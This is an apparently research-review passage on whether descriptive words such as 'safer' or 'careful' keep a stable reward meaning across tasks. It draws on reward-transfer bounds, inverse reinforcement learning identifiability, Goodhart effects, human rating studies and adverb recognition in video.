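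The middle term measures the part of the reward that the features can't express, and it includes the error from a word whose meaning has shifted. If the new reward is φ_new · w and the system still computes φ_old, the gap is (φ_new − φ_old) · w, which is the shift in each feature times its weight, summed over the features. Refitting the weights helps only as far as some combination of the old features can approximate the new one. Training on more tasks shrinks the term before it and more data shrinks the term after it, but neither reduces the gap.

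We can find the size of C₂ by adding up the discounted reward errors. If the system's reward is wrong by at most δ at each step, its estimate of any policy's value is wrong by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). It may overrate the policy it picks by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so it can lose up to 2δ/(1 − γ). When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee adds no information once δ reaches 0.5.

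Designers could avoid fixing φ in advance. Forward-backward representations, for example, learn to predict which states will follow an action. They have no separate error term for rewards that can't be expressed, but they make errors in compressing the environment. Di Ventura and colleagues found that the two approaches had comparable total error in a small grid world, though from different sources. It may be easier to include more candidate features than seem necessary. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), in which one learner estimates another's reward, reports that its method still beat a baseline with two or five useless features added. With only a few labels, though, extra features make a learner more likely to fit coincidences.

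The environment can change along with the word. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the bound to tasks with different dynamics, where the same action can have different results, by adding two terms. One is small if at least one stored task had dynamics close to the new task's. The other is small only if all of them did, because any stored policy may determine the next action.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

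These bounds start from known rewards. A system that learns a word from behaviour has to infer the reward first, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour in one environment. A constant reward, for instance, is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every policy equally good.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious family of equivalent rewards in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that this changes no decision. Over a whole trajectory, the potential that one step adds is the potential that the next step subtracts, so everything cancels except the two ends:

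new total = old total + γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potentials are bounded, the term for the last state vanishes as the trajectory gets longer. The first state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method, called potential-based shaping, is the only transformation based on single transitions that preserves the best policies in every environment, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant.

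Shaping is harmless as long as the system computes it from the state that actually follows. It causes trouble when a learned reward depends on the action and encodes where that action used to lead. Suppose a robot learns "safer" in a kitchen where turning left takes it to a bay far from the stove and turning right takes it to one beside the stove. The true reward is 1 for being in the far bay, and γ is 0.9. The far bay has a potential of 1, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. The learned reward is then 0.9 for turning left and 1 − 1 = 0 for being in the far bay. Next, the robot moves to a mirror-image kitchen.

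| Kitchen | Turn | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Original | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror image | Left | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mirror image | Right | 0.9 | 0 |

No observation of the robot's choices in the original kitchen could distinguish the two rewards, but in the mirror-image kitchen the learned reward sends the robot to the stove. The person meant the same thing by "safer" in both kitchens, although the robot's behavior makes it look as if the meaning changed. The system had learned "turn left" under the name "safer". A failed transfer is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a word's meaning is unstable.

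Choices between short clips can expose some of this ambiguity. By the formula above, shaping changes how two clips compare whenever they start or end in states with different potentials, so labels on varied clips contain information that complete demonstrations lack.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tackle the problem by restricting what a reward can depend on. Their system learns two functions at once, a reward g(s) that looks only at the current state and a function h that absorbs shaping:

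f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

After training, the system discards h and transfers g. If the true reward also depends only on the state, g recovers it up to a constant, which doesn't affect any decision. The proof requires that chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Otherwise, the learner can't separate g from h. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a reward must depend on the state alone if it gives the right policy under all possible dynamics.

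In one experiment, an agent had to steer round a wall to a goal, and the researchers then moved the gap from the left side to the right. Only the state-only version of their method led the agent to the goal consistently. The other learned rewards encouraged the old path, as in the mirror-image kitchen. In another experiment, the method learned a reward for running forwards from a simulated four-legged "ant", and the researchers then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs. When trained on the transferred reward, the ant turned round and crawled with its hind legs. It scored 130, while training on the true reward scored 316 and the rival methods had negative scores.

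A state-only reward suits some words better than others. Distance from a stove is a property of a state, and so is speed if the state includes velocity. Gripping an egg gently may be a property of the action, in which case a state-only reward cannot represent it. The restriction can also lower performance even without any transfer. On half-cheetah, a standard running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

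### Learning from more than one environment

Observing the same person in different environments can also reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an agent that takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes, so that the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Even perfect knowledge of these frequencies in one environment does not determine the reward. With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 64 numbers. The frequencies in each state add up to 1, so they supply only 48 independent numbers, leaving 16 free, one for each state.

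Cao and colleagues consider an agent that acts in a second environment, or with a different discount. They prove that if the two settings differ enough, either no single reward fits both policies or the reward is fixed up to a constant. The case where no reward fits may be more interesting for words because, in principle, it can show that a word's meaning has shifted. The two policies supply 96 numbers and a single reward has 64, so if the agent meant something different by "careful" in the second setting, usually no single reward could fit both policies. In practice, a learner sees a limited number of choices, and unless someone checks the quality of the fit, the learner will return a compromise between the two meanings.

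Limited data cause a worse problem. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes a two-state world in which the agent wants to be in state 1. Its actions have no effect on where it goes in one environment and a slight effect in another. These two environments technically meet the condition for identifying the reward, yet a reward with the opposite sign, which penalises state 1, explains the agent's behaviour perfectly in the first and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, the reversed reward makes it leave. Similarly, watching a driver in a traffic jam doesn't show whether the driver likes speed.

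They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ between the sets of reward changes that leave behaviour unaltered in each environment. If the experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (K sin²(θ/2))

where K depends on the problem. The same quality of fit gives a guarantee about 66 times weaker at θ = 10° than at 90°. In a grid world with wind from the north for one expert and from the east for the other, stronger wind increased the angle and the rewards transferred better. With only one expert, the guarantee covers environments close to the original. The bounds describe the worst case and their constants can be enormous, so they are more useful for choosing training environments than for certifying a robot.

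*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing the environments in which to collect demonstrations. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment where it would learn most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, its transfer error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the number of environments. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

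All this work assumes that the demonstrator has one reward throughout, and Villin and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the features. So the theory explains how to find a word's direction if that direction is constant. The inference also depends on a model of how people turn preferences into actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it practically impossible to capture that relationship fully in a simple model.

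### Two directions for one word

Suppose, then, that the system has found the right direction in each task and the two directions differ. Medicine cupboards and fire exits, which need opposite opening forces to be safer, can serve as the two tasks if clear labelling makes both safer. With labelling as the first feature and opening force as the second, let the direction for "safer" be (0.8, 0.6) for cupboards and (0.8, −0.6) for exits. Both arrows have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is their dot product:

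c = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = 0.28

The angle is about 74°. To find what this costs, take two fire exits and let d be the difference between their features. The exit arrow ranks the pair by whether its dot product with d is positive, and the cupboard arrow does the same. Assume that d is equally likely to point anywhere. Each arrow gives a positive answer for the half-circle of differences centred on it. Two half-circles whose centres are θ apart disagree in two wedges, each θ wide, out of a full circle of 2π. The arrows therefore disagree on a share θ/π of pairs, and

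share ordered correctly = 1 − arccos(c)/π

The formula also holds with more than two features, because only the part of d in the plane containing the two arrows affects the answers. When reused for exits, the cupboard arrow orders 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The average of the two arrows, (0.8, 0), is the shared part. Subtracting it from each arrow leaves the task-specific residuals, (0, 0.6) for cupboards and (0, −0.6) for exits. Rescaled to length 1, the shared direction is (1, 0), which gives force no weight. Its cosine with either arrow is 0.8, so it orders about 80% of pairs correctly in both tasks. The next table varies the angle, keeping the arrows symmetrical about the labelling axis.

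| Angle between arrows | Cosine | Length of shared part | Correct with the other task's arrow | Correct with the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.98 | 89% | 94% |
| 74° | 0.28 | 0.80 | 59% | 80% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.71 | 50% | 75% |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.50 | 33% | 67% |
| 160° | −0.94 | 0.17 | 11% | 56% |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The two tasks' arrows have a shared part unless they point in exactly opposite directions. At 180° their average is zero, so labels based on it have nothing to do with safety in either task and are no more accurate than a coin flip. Reusing one task's arrow in the other becomes worse than guessing at a much smaller angle.

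The same split works for any number of tasks. The shared part is the average of all the arrows, and each arrow's residual is what remains after subtracting that average. If every arrow has length 1, the squared length of the shared part and the average squared length of the residuals add up to 1. In the example, these are 0.64 and 0.36. The CARE method learns a split of this kind from data. Some robot systems calibrate their features so that context can alter them.

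The average of two arrows at right angles orders 75% of pairs correctly in each task only because it contains half of each arrow. The average of ten arrows at right angles to one another orders 60% of pairs correctly in each of the ten tasks, though the arrows share no meaning. In an eleventh task, whose arrow is at right angles to the other ten, it would order 50% correctly. To show that a direction captures shared meaning, one therefore has to test it on a task that did not contribute to it.

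The accuracy also depends on which exits are on offer, not just on the cosine. If the exits vary twice as much in labelling as in force, stretching the labelling axis by a factor of two changes the arrows to (1.6, 0.6) and (1.6, −0.6). Their cosine is 0.75, and the cupboard arrow is right for 77% of pairs. If force varies twice as much as labelling, the cosine falls to −0.38 and the arrow is right for only 37%. The two meanings of "safer" are the same in both cases, so an experimenter could make the word look stable or unstable by choosing different exits.

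### Why a small angle can be expensive

A system that optimises a reward looks for the best behaviour it can find, and accuracy on typical pairs may reveal little about that behaviour. The effect of an error in the reward depends heavily on the range of options. If they fill a circle of radius 1, the system picks the point on the edge in the direction its own reward favours, and its score is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the right one. An error of 10° lowers the score by 1.5%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove something similar for agents that keep some randomness in their choices. The loss is at most proportional to the squared distance between the two rewards, so small errors do very little harm.

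A small error in the learned reward can do more harm when the set of options has sharp corners. Suppose "careful" in a new task means only how steadily the arm carries a cup, so the true arrow is (1, 0), but the learned arrow is (1, 0.1), which gives a little weight to the number of pauses. The angle between them is 5.7°, so by the formula the learned arrow orders 97% of evenly spread pairs correctly. The arm can stand still, at (0, 0), carry the cup steadily without pausing, at (1, 0), jerk it along with twelve pauses, at (0, 12), or mix these. The learned reward is 1 for the steady motion and 1.2 for the jerky one, so full optimisation picks the jerky one, whose true value is 0.

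Training looks successful at first. Suppose an arm's behaviour starts at (0, 0) and always changes in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. The arm becomes steadier until its true value reaches 0.99. Its behaviour then reaches the edge between the two moving options and follows it towards twelve pauses, while the true value falls to zero. The result also changes abruptly with the angle. If the weight on pauses had been below 1/12, an error of less than 4.8°, the arm would have stopped at the perfect motion.

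Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that this geometry is general. If one describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies form a shape with flat faces and corners, and a reward is a direction across it. As the learned reward turns away from the true one, the best policy under the learned reward stays at the same corner until it switches abruptly to another. In 19.3% of experiments in small simulated environments with randomly generated pairs of rewards, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. They also derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids this fall.

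### What the calculations leave out

The two-task example assumes that both tasks have the same axes. A cupboard and a fire exit both have an opening force, but an arm and a program share a space only if someone builds or learns one. The angle between two arrows then depends partly on how that space was made. Arrows also don't represent changes of standard or disagreements between users within one task.

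The calculation also assumes that the right answer to each comparison is known, but experimenters usually have only people's judgements. Suppose a shared direction orders 80% of pairs correctly, and the people checking it are also right 80% of the time, with mistakes independent of the direction's. Their answers will match the direction's on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. A direction that had not shifted would get the same score if the people checking it were right 68% of the time. To tell a change in a word's meaning from noise in the ratings, experimenters need to know how consistently people apply the word within a single task.

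## Rating studies: whether people apply a descriptive word consistently

People may disagree about how a word applies, such as which of two films is funnier. A word's meaning may also change between domains (kinds of things that people judge, such as films), as when one person calls both a cup of coffee and an argument strong. Disagreement between people makes a word direction hard to learn and check, even within one domain. A change in meaning between domains is more serious for a shared reward vocabulary, and it can happen even when everybody agrees. Most rating studies can't detect this change because they stay within one domain or use different people in each.

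### Scales that depend on the thing rated

In the 1950s, the psychologists Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire on which people rate a concept on scales between opposite adjectives, such as "kind" and "cruel". Researchers then use factor analysis to find groups of scales whose ratings rise and fall together, and treat each group as one underlying dimension, or factor.

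Early results suggested that a small, fixed set of dimensions might be enough. According to *Bi-dimensional semantic scales*, Osgood and Suci began with 50 scales, and two different factor analyses produced the same three factors. In *Two Types of Factors in the Analysis of Semantic Differential Attitude Data*, Mayerberg and Bean (1978) call these factors evaluation, potency and activity, and report that they recur across many studies of mixed concepts.

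The scales were less predictable when researchers looked at particular kinds of concept. Mayerberg and Bean cite a 1957 book in which Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum had already noticed that a scale's meaning and its correlations with other scales can differ greatly between concepts. Psychologists call this concept-scale interaction. Darnell, in *A Technique for Determining the Evaluative Discrimination Capacity and Polarity*, similarly concluded that a scale that separates good from bad for one concept may not do so for an unrelated one.

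Concept-scale interaction can occur even when a word keeps its meaning. Ratings of "large" rise with ratings of "good" for profits and fall with them for losses, because people prefer large profits and small losses. The two relationships can cancel out if a researcher pools the data. "Large" refers to an amount of money in both cases, and only the desirability of a larger amount differs. Psychologists have also traced some apparent interactions to the way researchers collect and analyse the ratings.

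In one of Mayerberg and Bean's two sets of questionnaires, 311 education students rated six mathematical concepts, such as algebra and statistics, on 14 scales that were all supposed to measure evaluation. The scales did not form a single factor. "Simple" and "easy" grouped together, as did "valuable", "meaningful", "important" and "useful", while "good" formed its own factor. Other factors grouped most of the scales for a single concept, which suggests that a student's general liking for a subject influenced most of their answers about it.

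In the other set, 584 first-year students rated three academic concepts (studying, learning and reading) and three concepts about themselves (my past, my real self and my ideal self) on 15 scales. Only one of the 14 factors covered both domains, and it consisted of "excitable" and "tense". Since the same students rated both domains, differences between groups of people can't explain the split.

The near-absence of factors spanning both domains isn't good evidence that the words changed their meaning. "Useful" would form such a factor only if the students who rated studying as especially useful also tended to rate their own past as especially useful. There is little reason to expect this, even if "useful" means exactly the same thing in both domains. Mayerberg and Bean did not expect it either. They took the near-absence of such factors as a sign that the students were not just answering out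 of habit, for example by always choosing the ends of the scales. To detect a change of meaning, researchers need information about the rated things that doesn't come from the ratings.

### Whether people store senses separately

Psycholinguists have studied how people store a word with several related senses, such as "paper", which can mean a material or a newspaper. In experiments published in 2001, Devorah Klein and Gregory Murphy asked people whether short phrases made sense. People responded faster and more accurately to a phrase like "shredded paper" when the phrase before it had used "paper" in the same sense, as in "wrapping paper", than when it had used the other sense, as in "liberal paper". Memory tests gave a similar result. Switching between related senses hurt performance about as much as switching between the unrelated meanings of a homonym. Klein and Murphy concluded that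 people store the senses separately and that the senses share little or no core meaning.

Ekaterini Klepousniotou, Debra Titone and Carolina Romero replied in 2008 with a similar task, sorting words by how much their senses overlap. Context had less effect on words with highly overlapping senses, so Klein and Murphy's conclusion may not hold for all polysemous words. *Informational Space of Meaning for Scientific Texts* (2020) reports that most studies favour overlapping representations over separate ones. In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), Haber and Poesio asked people to rate how similar a word's meaning was in different sentences. Ratings for polysemous words fell between those for identical meanings and those for unrelated ones.

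If people store senses separately, a designer might want one word direction for each sense. If the senses overlap, a shared direction with a residual for each sense seems more natural. But how people store senses is weak evidence for how to represent them as vectors. *Shades of meaning* (2023) points out that leading psychological theories assume a geometry for ambiguous words without evidence of how it might arise. Reaction times also don't show whether two senses would rank behaviours in the same order. For example, a reader might need a moment to switch from "fast car" to "fast motorway", even though both can be measured in kilometres per hour.

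### How far people agree about films

Recommender systems have to interpret requests such as "something less violent", so their designers have reason to measure how people use these words. In *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021) call "violent" a soft attribute. People can sensibly call one film more violent than another, but they can't verify that a film is violent as a fact everyone must accept.

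One study took 60 soft attributes from recorded conversations about films. Raters first marked which of 300 popular films they had seen. For each attribute, a rater then received one of the films they had seen as an anchor, usually with ten others, and sorted the others by whether the attribute applied to them less than to the anchor, about the same, or more. Because raters only made comparisons, two people with different thresholds for calling a film violent could still agree on which film was more violent. The study produced about 250,000 pairwise comparisons.

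Balog and colleagues describe their agreement score as the share of paired judgements that don't conflict, counting a tie as agreement. But their printed formula gives a pair of films 0.5 instead of 0 when two raters put them in opposite orders. Since most pairs had exactly two raters, the share of pairs put in opposite orders is roughly 2 × (1 − score).

| Attribute | Published agreement score | Film pairs with opposite answers |
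|---|---|---|
| Scary | 0.962 | 8% |
| Funny | 0.949 | 10% |
| Violent | 0.946 | 11% |
| Romantic | 0.885 | 23% |
| Original | 0.808 | 38% |
| Boring | 0.791 | 42% |
| Overrated | 0.766 | 47% |

Two raters who guessed at random would give opposite answers about 46% of the time, allowing for a few ties. Knowing which film one person considers more overrated therefore doesn't seem to help predict another person's view. Balog and colleagues observe that many attributes with low agreement concern personal preference. People agree much more on words that describe a film's content than on words that express how much they liked it.

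These figures limit how often a single direction can match people's judgements. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently finds it with probability p. Two raters then conflict on 2p(1 − p) of pairs. Solving for p gives about 94% for "violent" and 70% for "boring". A direction that matches 70% of people's judgements could therefore be right on every comparison for "boring", but would be wrong on some for "violent".

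The attributes did not include "safe", since people rarely use that word to ask for a film. Balog and colleagues mention earlier work by Craig Boutilier and others, who proposed that buyers give different weights to different aspects of a car's safety but tested this only in simulations.

### Looking for personal senses

A low agreement score could hide several groups of people who each use the word consistently. Balog and colleagues suggest that "funny" means slapstick to some viewers and peculiar characters to others. Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, searched for such groups with concept activation vectors. A concept activation vector is a word direction that researchers find inside a model after training it for some other purpose. Their method works as follows:

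1. Train a recommender system on star ratings alone. It learns an embedding φ for each film and a vector for each viewer, and predicts a rating from their dot product.
2. Pick a tag, such as "violent". For each viewer who has used it, pair the films they tagged "violent" with films they tagged only with other words.
3. Fit a vector ψ so that, in as many pairs as possible, ψ · φ is higher for the film tagged "violent".
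4. To look for several senses, divide the viewers into groups and fit a separate ψ for each group. Move each viewer to the group whose ψ best orders that viewer's own pairs, then refit the vectors. Repeat until the groups stop changing.
5. Start with one group, and keep adding groups until the improvement in accuracy becomes negligible.

Each comparison in step 3 uses films tagged by a single viewer, so it doesn't matter if one viewer needs more bloodshed than another before calling a film violent. Göpfert and colleagues call this difference in thresholds "subjectivity of degree", and a difference in how viewers rank the films by violence "subjectivity of sense". The first is a change of standard and the second is a change of dimension, but between people rather than between tasks.

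Göpfert and colleagues tested whether the method can recover a word's senses by creating words whose senses they knew. For example, they replaced the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" with "funny", and gave each viewer only one of the three senses. A single direction ordered 70.5% of pairs correctly, and separate directions for groups of viewers raised this to 87.4%. For "horror", which they took from the films' official genres and expected to have one sense, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 83.3%.

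Adding groups can improve accuracy even when there are no senses to find. Göpfert and colleagues also made up a tag based on whether a film came out in an odd or even year, which should have nothing to do with anyone's taste. Accuracy was 50.5% with one direction, about what guessing would give, but 59.3% with several. Part of any improvement from extra senses may therefore come from fitting coincidences.

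Göpfert and colleagues then trained directions on the comparisons from Balog and colleagues, using 80 raters at a time and testing on the other 20. The rank correlation rose from 0.52 with one direction per word to 0.67 with several. This means roughly 83% of pairs were ordered correctly, up from 76%, counting clear differences double. The method found about four senses per word on average, and they conclude that people's senses of these words differ substantially. That conclusion is plausible, but four is probably too many. In a related test, which used directions learned from tags, they chose each rater's sense using the same answers they then tried to predict.

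"Funny" was one of the more subjective tags in this work, although Balog's raters rarely disagreed about it. These findings can both be true because Balog and colleagues deliberately chose films from across the range for each attribute, and someone who prefers satire to slapstick can still agree that either is funnier than a war film. As with the fire exits in the previous section, the result depends on which options people compare.

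Göpfert and colleagues also acknowledge that straight directions can't represent a preference for a moderate amount of an attribute, which matters for rewards. If a viewer's liking for a film is linear in its embedding, the viewer must want either as much violence as possible or as little as possible. Balog and colleagues make the related point that someone who asks for a film less violent than a very violent one is probably not asking for a film with no violence at all.

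These studies all measure differences between people's ratings of films, so they can't show whether "violent" refers to the same quantity in films and in, say, sports.

### One name for several qualities

Researchers who build text generators often ask people to score the output for qualities such as fluency and clarity, then compare the scores with those in other papers. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined whether these names refer to the same qualities from one paper to the next. They collected 165 papers from 2000 to 2019, which contained 478 evaluations under 204 names. After reading whatever definitions and questions the papers supplied, they reduced the 204 names to 71 distinct criteria.

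The same name often covered different criteria. "Fluency" corresponded to 15 criteria or combinations of criteria, "readability" to 10 and "clarity" to 4. In some papers "fluent" meant that a text was grammatical, and in others that it seemed human. Different names also often referred to the same quality.

The figure of 15 is uncertain. The papers gave no definition for 279 of the evaluations and omitted the question that raters had answered for 311. Howcroft and colleagues also had trouble agreeing on which criterion a paper had measured. In their tests, agreement never exceeded 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

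The survey also can't show why the meanings varied, because the papers had different researchers, raters and tasks, which ranged from summaries to dialogue. The meaning of "fluency" may have shifted because a good summary differs from a good reply in conversation, or because two laboratories working on the same task defined it differently.

As a remedy, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) provides 111 criteria, each with a standard name and a definition that completes the sentence "A better system...". It also groups the criteria by whether a rater should look at the output alone or compare it with the input, a target output or something external.

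Belz and colleagues give one example that is encouraging for "faster". They compare a study in which eight people booked flights by talking to a dialogue system with another in which 200 people used search engines to look things up. They argue that both studies measured the same quality, which they name task completion speed, because in both a better system lets the user finish sooner. "Fluency" is used much less consistently. Of three papers from 2020, one hardly defined it, one used it to mean grammatical correctness, and one used it to mean correct grammar together with correct logic.

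Designers of a reward vocabulary could use this approach by storing a definition with each direction. An entry for "time until the user finishes the task" could carry over from booking flights to searching the web. For a coding assistant, the designer would have to decide whether the user's task ends when the program arrives or when it has finished running. But the consistency would then come from the definition rather than the word, and the system would still have to determine which definition a person means by "faster".

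Four years after the 2020 survey, Belz, Mille and colleagues, in *QCET*, found that the names and definitions of evaluation criteria still differed widely. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used a language model to match the criteria in 3,334 papers to an earlier version of the taxonomy. They gave the model only the name of each criterion, so they couldn't tell when one name had two meanings.

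The results show that language models used as judges agree less with people on some specific qualities than on overall quality. The median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. Correlations this low could mean that the models judge badly, or that models and people apply different definitions.

### Agreement within a domain and change between domains

When two raters compare films on "scary" or "violent", they give opposite answers for only about one pair of films in ten. This agreement doesn't show that reward functions can share such words across tasks, because a word that people apply consistently to films could still have the opposite meaning in another domain.

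Suppose 100 people judge which of two medicine cupboards is safer, and then which of two fire exits is safer, when the options in each pair differ only in the force needed to open them. Everyone picks the stiffer cupboard and the easier exit. Although the raters agree perfectly in both domains, a direction for "safer" learned from the cupboards would rank every pair of exits in the wrong order.

The opposite is possible too. Half of a group might find slapstick funnier than satire and the other half might find satire funnier, while each person's preference is the same for books as for films.

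| Judgement | Two random people agree within a domain | One person's direction is right in the other domain |
|---|---|---|
| Which cupboard or exit is safer | 100% | 0% |
| Whether slapstick or satire is funnier | 50% | 100% |

In the second case a system needs to know who is speaking, but it doesn't need to relearn the word for each domain. An experimenter who sees only the agreement scores would draw the wrong conclusion about both words.

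To separate the two effects, a study would need the same people to apply the same word in both domains, to things with known measurements. Researchers could then fit a direction for each person in each domain, and check whether a person's direction changes more between domains than directions differ between people. They would also have to repeat some comparisons, because people sometimes contradict themselves. Mayerberg and Bean had the same people rate both domains, but "my past" has no measurements to compare the ratings with. Balog and colleagues say their sorting procedure would work outside films, so it could supply the comparisons.

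The experiment is easiest when the two domains share a measurable property, such as the force needed to open a cupboard or an exit. To compare careful driving with careful proofreading, researchers would first have to find something they could measure in both.

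## Recognising adverbs and attributes in video, images and simulated commands

Quick spreading and quick mixing might have visible features in common, but careful driving and careful proofreading may have none. Computer vision researchers have studied this problem since at least the early 2010s, because they wanted models that could recognise descriptive words in images and video. They usually trained one model per word on every example of that word, whatever it described. Several groups then tested whether one model per word was enough. Most of these experiments date from 2014 to 2023, and newer systems have beaten some of their scores.

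### One transformation for each adverb

Doughty, Laptev and colleagues (2019) used YouTube videos about cooking, DIY and car maintenance in *Action Modifiers*. When a narrator says "start by quickly rolling our lemons", the sentence supplies a verb and an adverb for that part of the video. They kept six adverbs in three opposite pairs (quickly and slowly, finely and coarsely, partially and completely), which modified 72 actions in total.

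Their system represents every clip and phrase as a vector of 300 numbers in one shared space. A verb such as "roll" has a vector z, and an adverb such as "quickly" is a matrix W, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another, so the vector for "roll quickly" is Wz. Training moves each clip closer to the phrase that describes it than to the same verb with the opposite adverb. To label a new clip, the system is given the verb and ranks the six adverbs by how close each resulting phrase is to the clip.

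A clip scores 1 if the system ranks the correct adverb first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average score, called mean average precision, was 0.719, while a random order would score 0.408. When the system only had to choose between an adverb and its opposite, it was right 80.8% of the time. The test clips came from tasks not in the training data.

This result seems encouraging for a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't show that an adverb moves every verb in the same direction. "Quickly" is a matrix W that moves a verb's vector z by Wz − z, which depends on the verb. Suppose "spread" is (1, 0), "mix" is (0, 1), and W doubles the first number and sets the second to zero. Then "quickly" moves "spread" by (1, 0) and "mix" by (0, −1), which are at right angles. Doughty and colleagues also tested a version with a shared direction, in which each adverb adds the same learned vector to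 every verb. Its accuracy was 74.9%, about six points lower, a difference of about 21 of the 349 test clips. A more flexible, nonlinear transformation did no better than the shared direction, which they attributed to overfitting.

The single matrix for "coarsely" may also encode an unrelated meaning for each verb, because it has 90,000 entries and only has to handle 72 verbs. As long as no verb's vector is a weighted sum of the others, a matrix of this size can map the 72 verb vectors to any 72 chosen vectors. Testing it on verbs that never appeared with "coarsely" in training would show whether it had learned anything general.

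### Whether the verb changes what the adverb does

Moltisanti, Keller and colleagues argue in *Learning Action Changes by Measuring Verb-Adverb Textual Relationships* (2023) that the same adverb can change different actions in different ways. For example, a person grinds coffee coarsely by changing the setting on the grinder, but sprays something coarsely by using the can more sparingly.

Their method estimates from text alone how much an adverb should change each action. Let g be a model that turns a phrase into an embedding. For "chop finely", the first estimate is the distance

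d = ‖g(chop finely) − g(chop coarsely)‖

For a given adverb, d turned out to be nearly the same for most verbs. Moltisanti and colleagues explain that d ignores whether the verb and the adverb belong together. Nobody runs thinly, so swapping "thinly" for "thickly" after "run" shouldn't count as a meaningful change, but the embedding moves anyway. They therefore multiplied d by the cosine between the verb's embedding and the adverb's:

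δ = d × cos(g(chop), g(finely))

If d is 1 for both "chop finely" and "pour finely", and the cosines are 0.6 and 0.1 (invented numbers), then δ is 0.6 for chopping and 0.1 for pouring. In the paper's data, δ was large for "finely" and "coarsely" with "chop", "mince", "mash" and "grate", as one would hope. A network then takes each clip as input and learns to output δ for the correct adverb, −δ for its opposite and 0 for the rest.

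This repair captures how much an adverb matters to a verb, but not how it changes the verb. Because d is a length, it would be the same whether "coarsely" moved "grind" and "spray" in the same direction or in opposite ones. The coffee example describes a change of dimension, which δ can't represent. A more direct test would compare the direction from "grind finely" to "grind coarsely" with the direction from "spray finely" to "spray coarsely".

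Moltisanti and colleagues also built a cleaner dataset, Adverbs in Recipes, with 7,003 clips, 48 actions and 10 adverbs. At least three people checked each clip. In a later spot check, about 95% of the clips showed the action done as described, compared with 44% in the older data. The table gives results on both datasets. Its ranking score measures how well a method ranks clips for each adverb, so it isn't comparable with the 0.719 above.

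| Method | Older data: ranking | Older data: adverb or opposite | Recipes: ranking | Recipes: adverb or opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table that ignores the video | 0.446 | 78.6% | 0.491 | 85.4% |
| Doughty and colleagues | 0.406 | 79.6% | 0.509 | 85.7% |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.562 | 78.6% | 0.606 | 84.1% |
| Moltisanti and colleagues, δ fixed at 1 | 0.320 | 70.6% | 0.554 | 83.7% |
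| Moltisanti and colleagues, full method | 0.555 | 79.9% | 0.613 | 84.7% |

The full method ranks clips much better than the one-matrix method, and it beats the version that ignores how well the verb and adverb fit. But an ordinary classifier that doesn't use δ ranks clips about as well, so most of the improvement over the one-matrix method can't be credited to the verb-adverb distances. The one-matrix method is slightly better at choosing between opposites in the recipe data.

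The look-up table does not use the video. It picks whichever adverb occurred more often with that verb in training, and its accuracy in choosing between opposite adverbs is within about one percentage point of the best method's on both datasets. A system can therefore appear to recognise how finely food is chopped when it has only learned what narrators usually say about chopping. This makes these accuracies weak evidence that an adverb has a common visual meaning across actions. A test set with equal numbers of "finely" and "coarsely" clips for each verb would reduce the look-up table's accuracy to 50%.

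Another test ran the systems without the verb as input. On the older data, the one-matrix method fell from 79.6% to 60.1%, and the full method of Moltisanti and colleagues fell from 79.9% to 72.4%. Geach's account of attributive words would predict this drop, but the look-up table also fell, to 56.0%, so some of the loss occurred because the systems could no longer use the narrators' habits.

### The missing "carefully"

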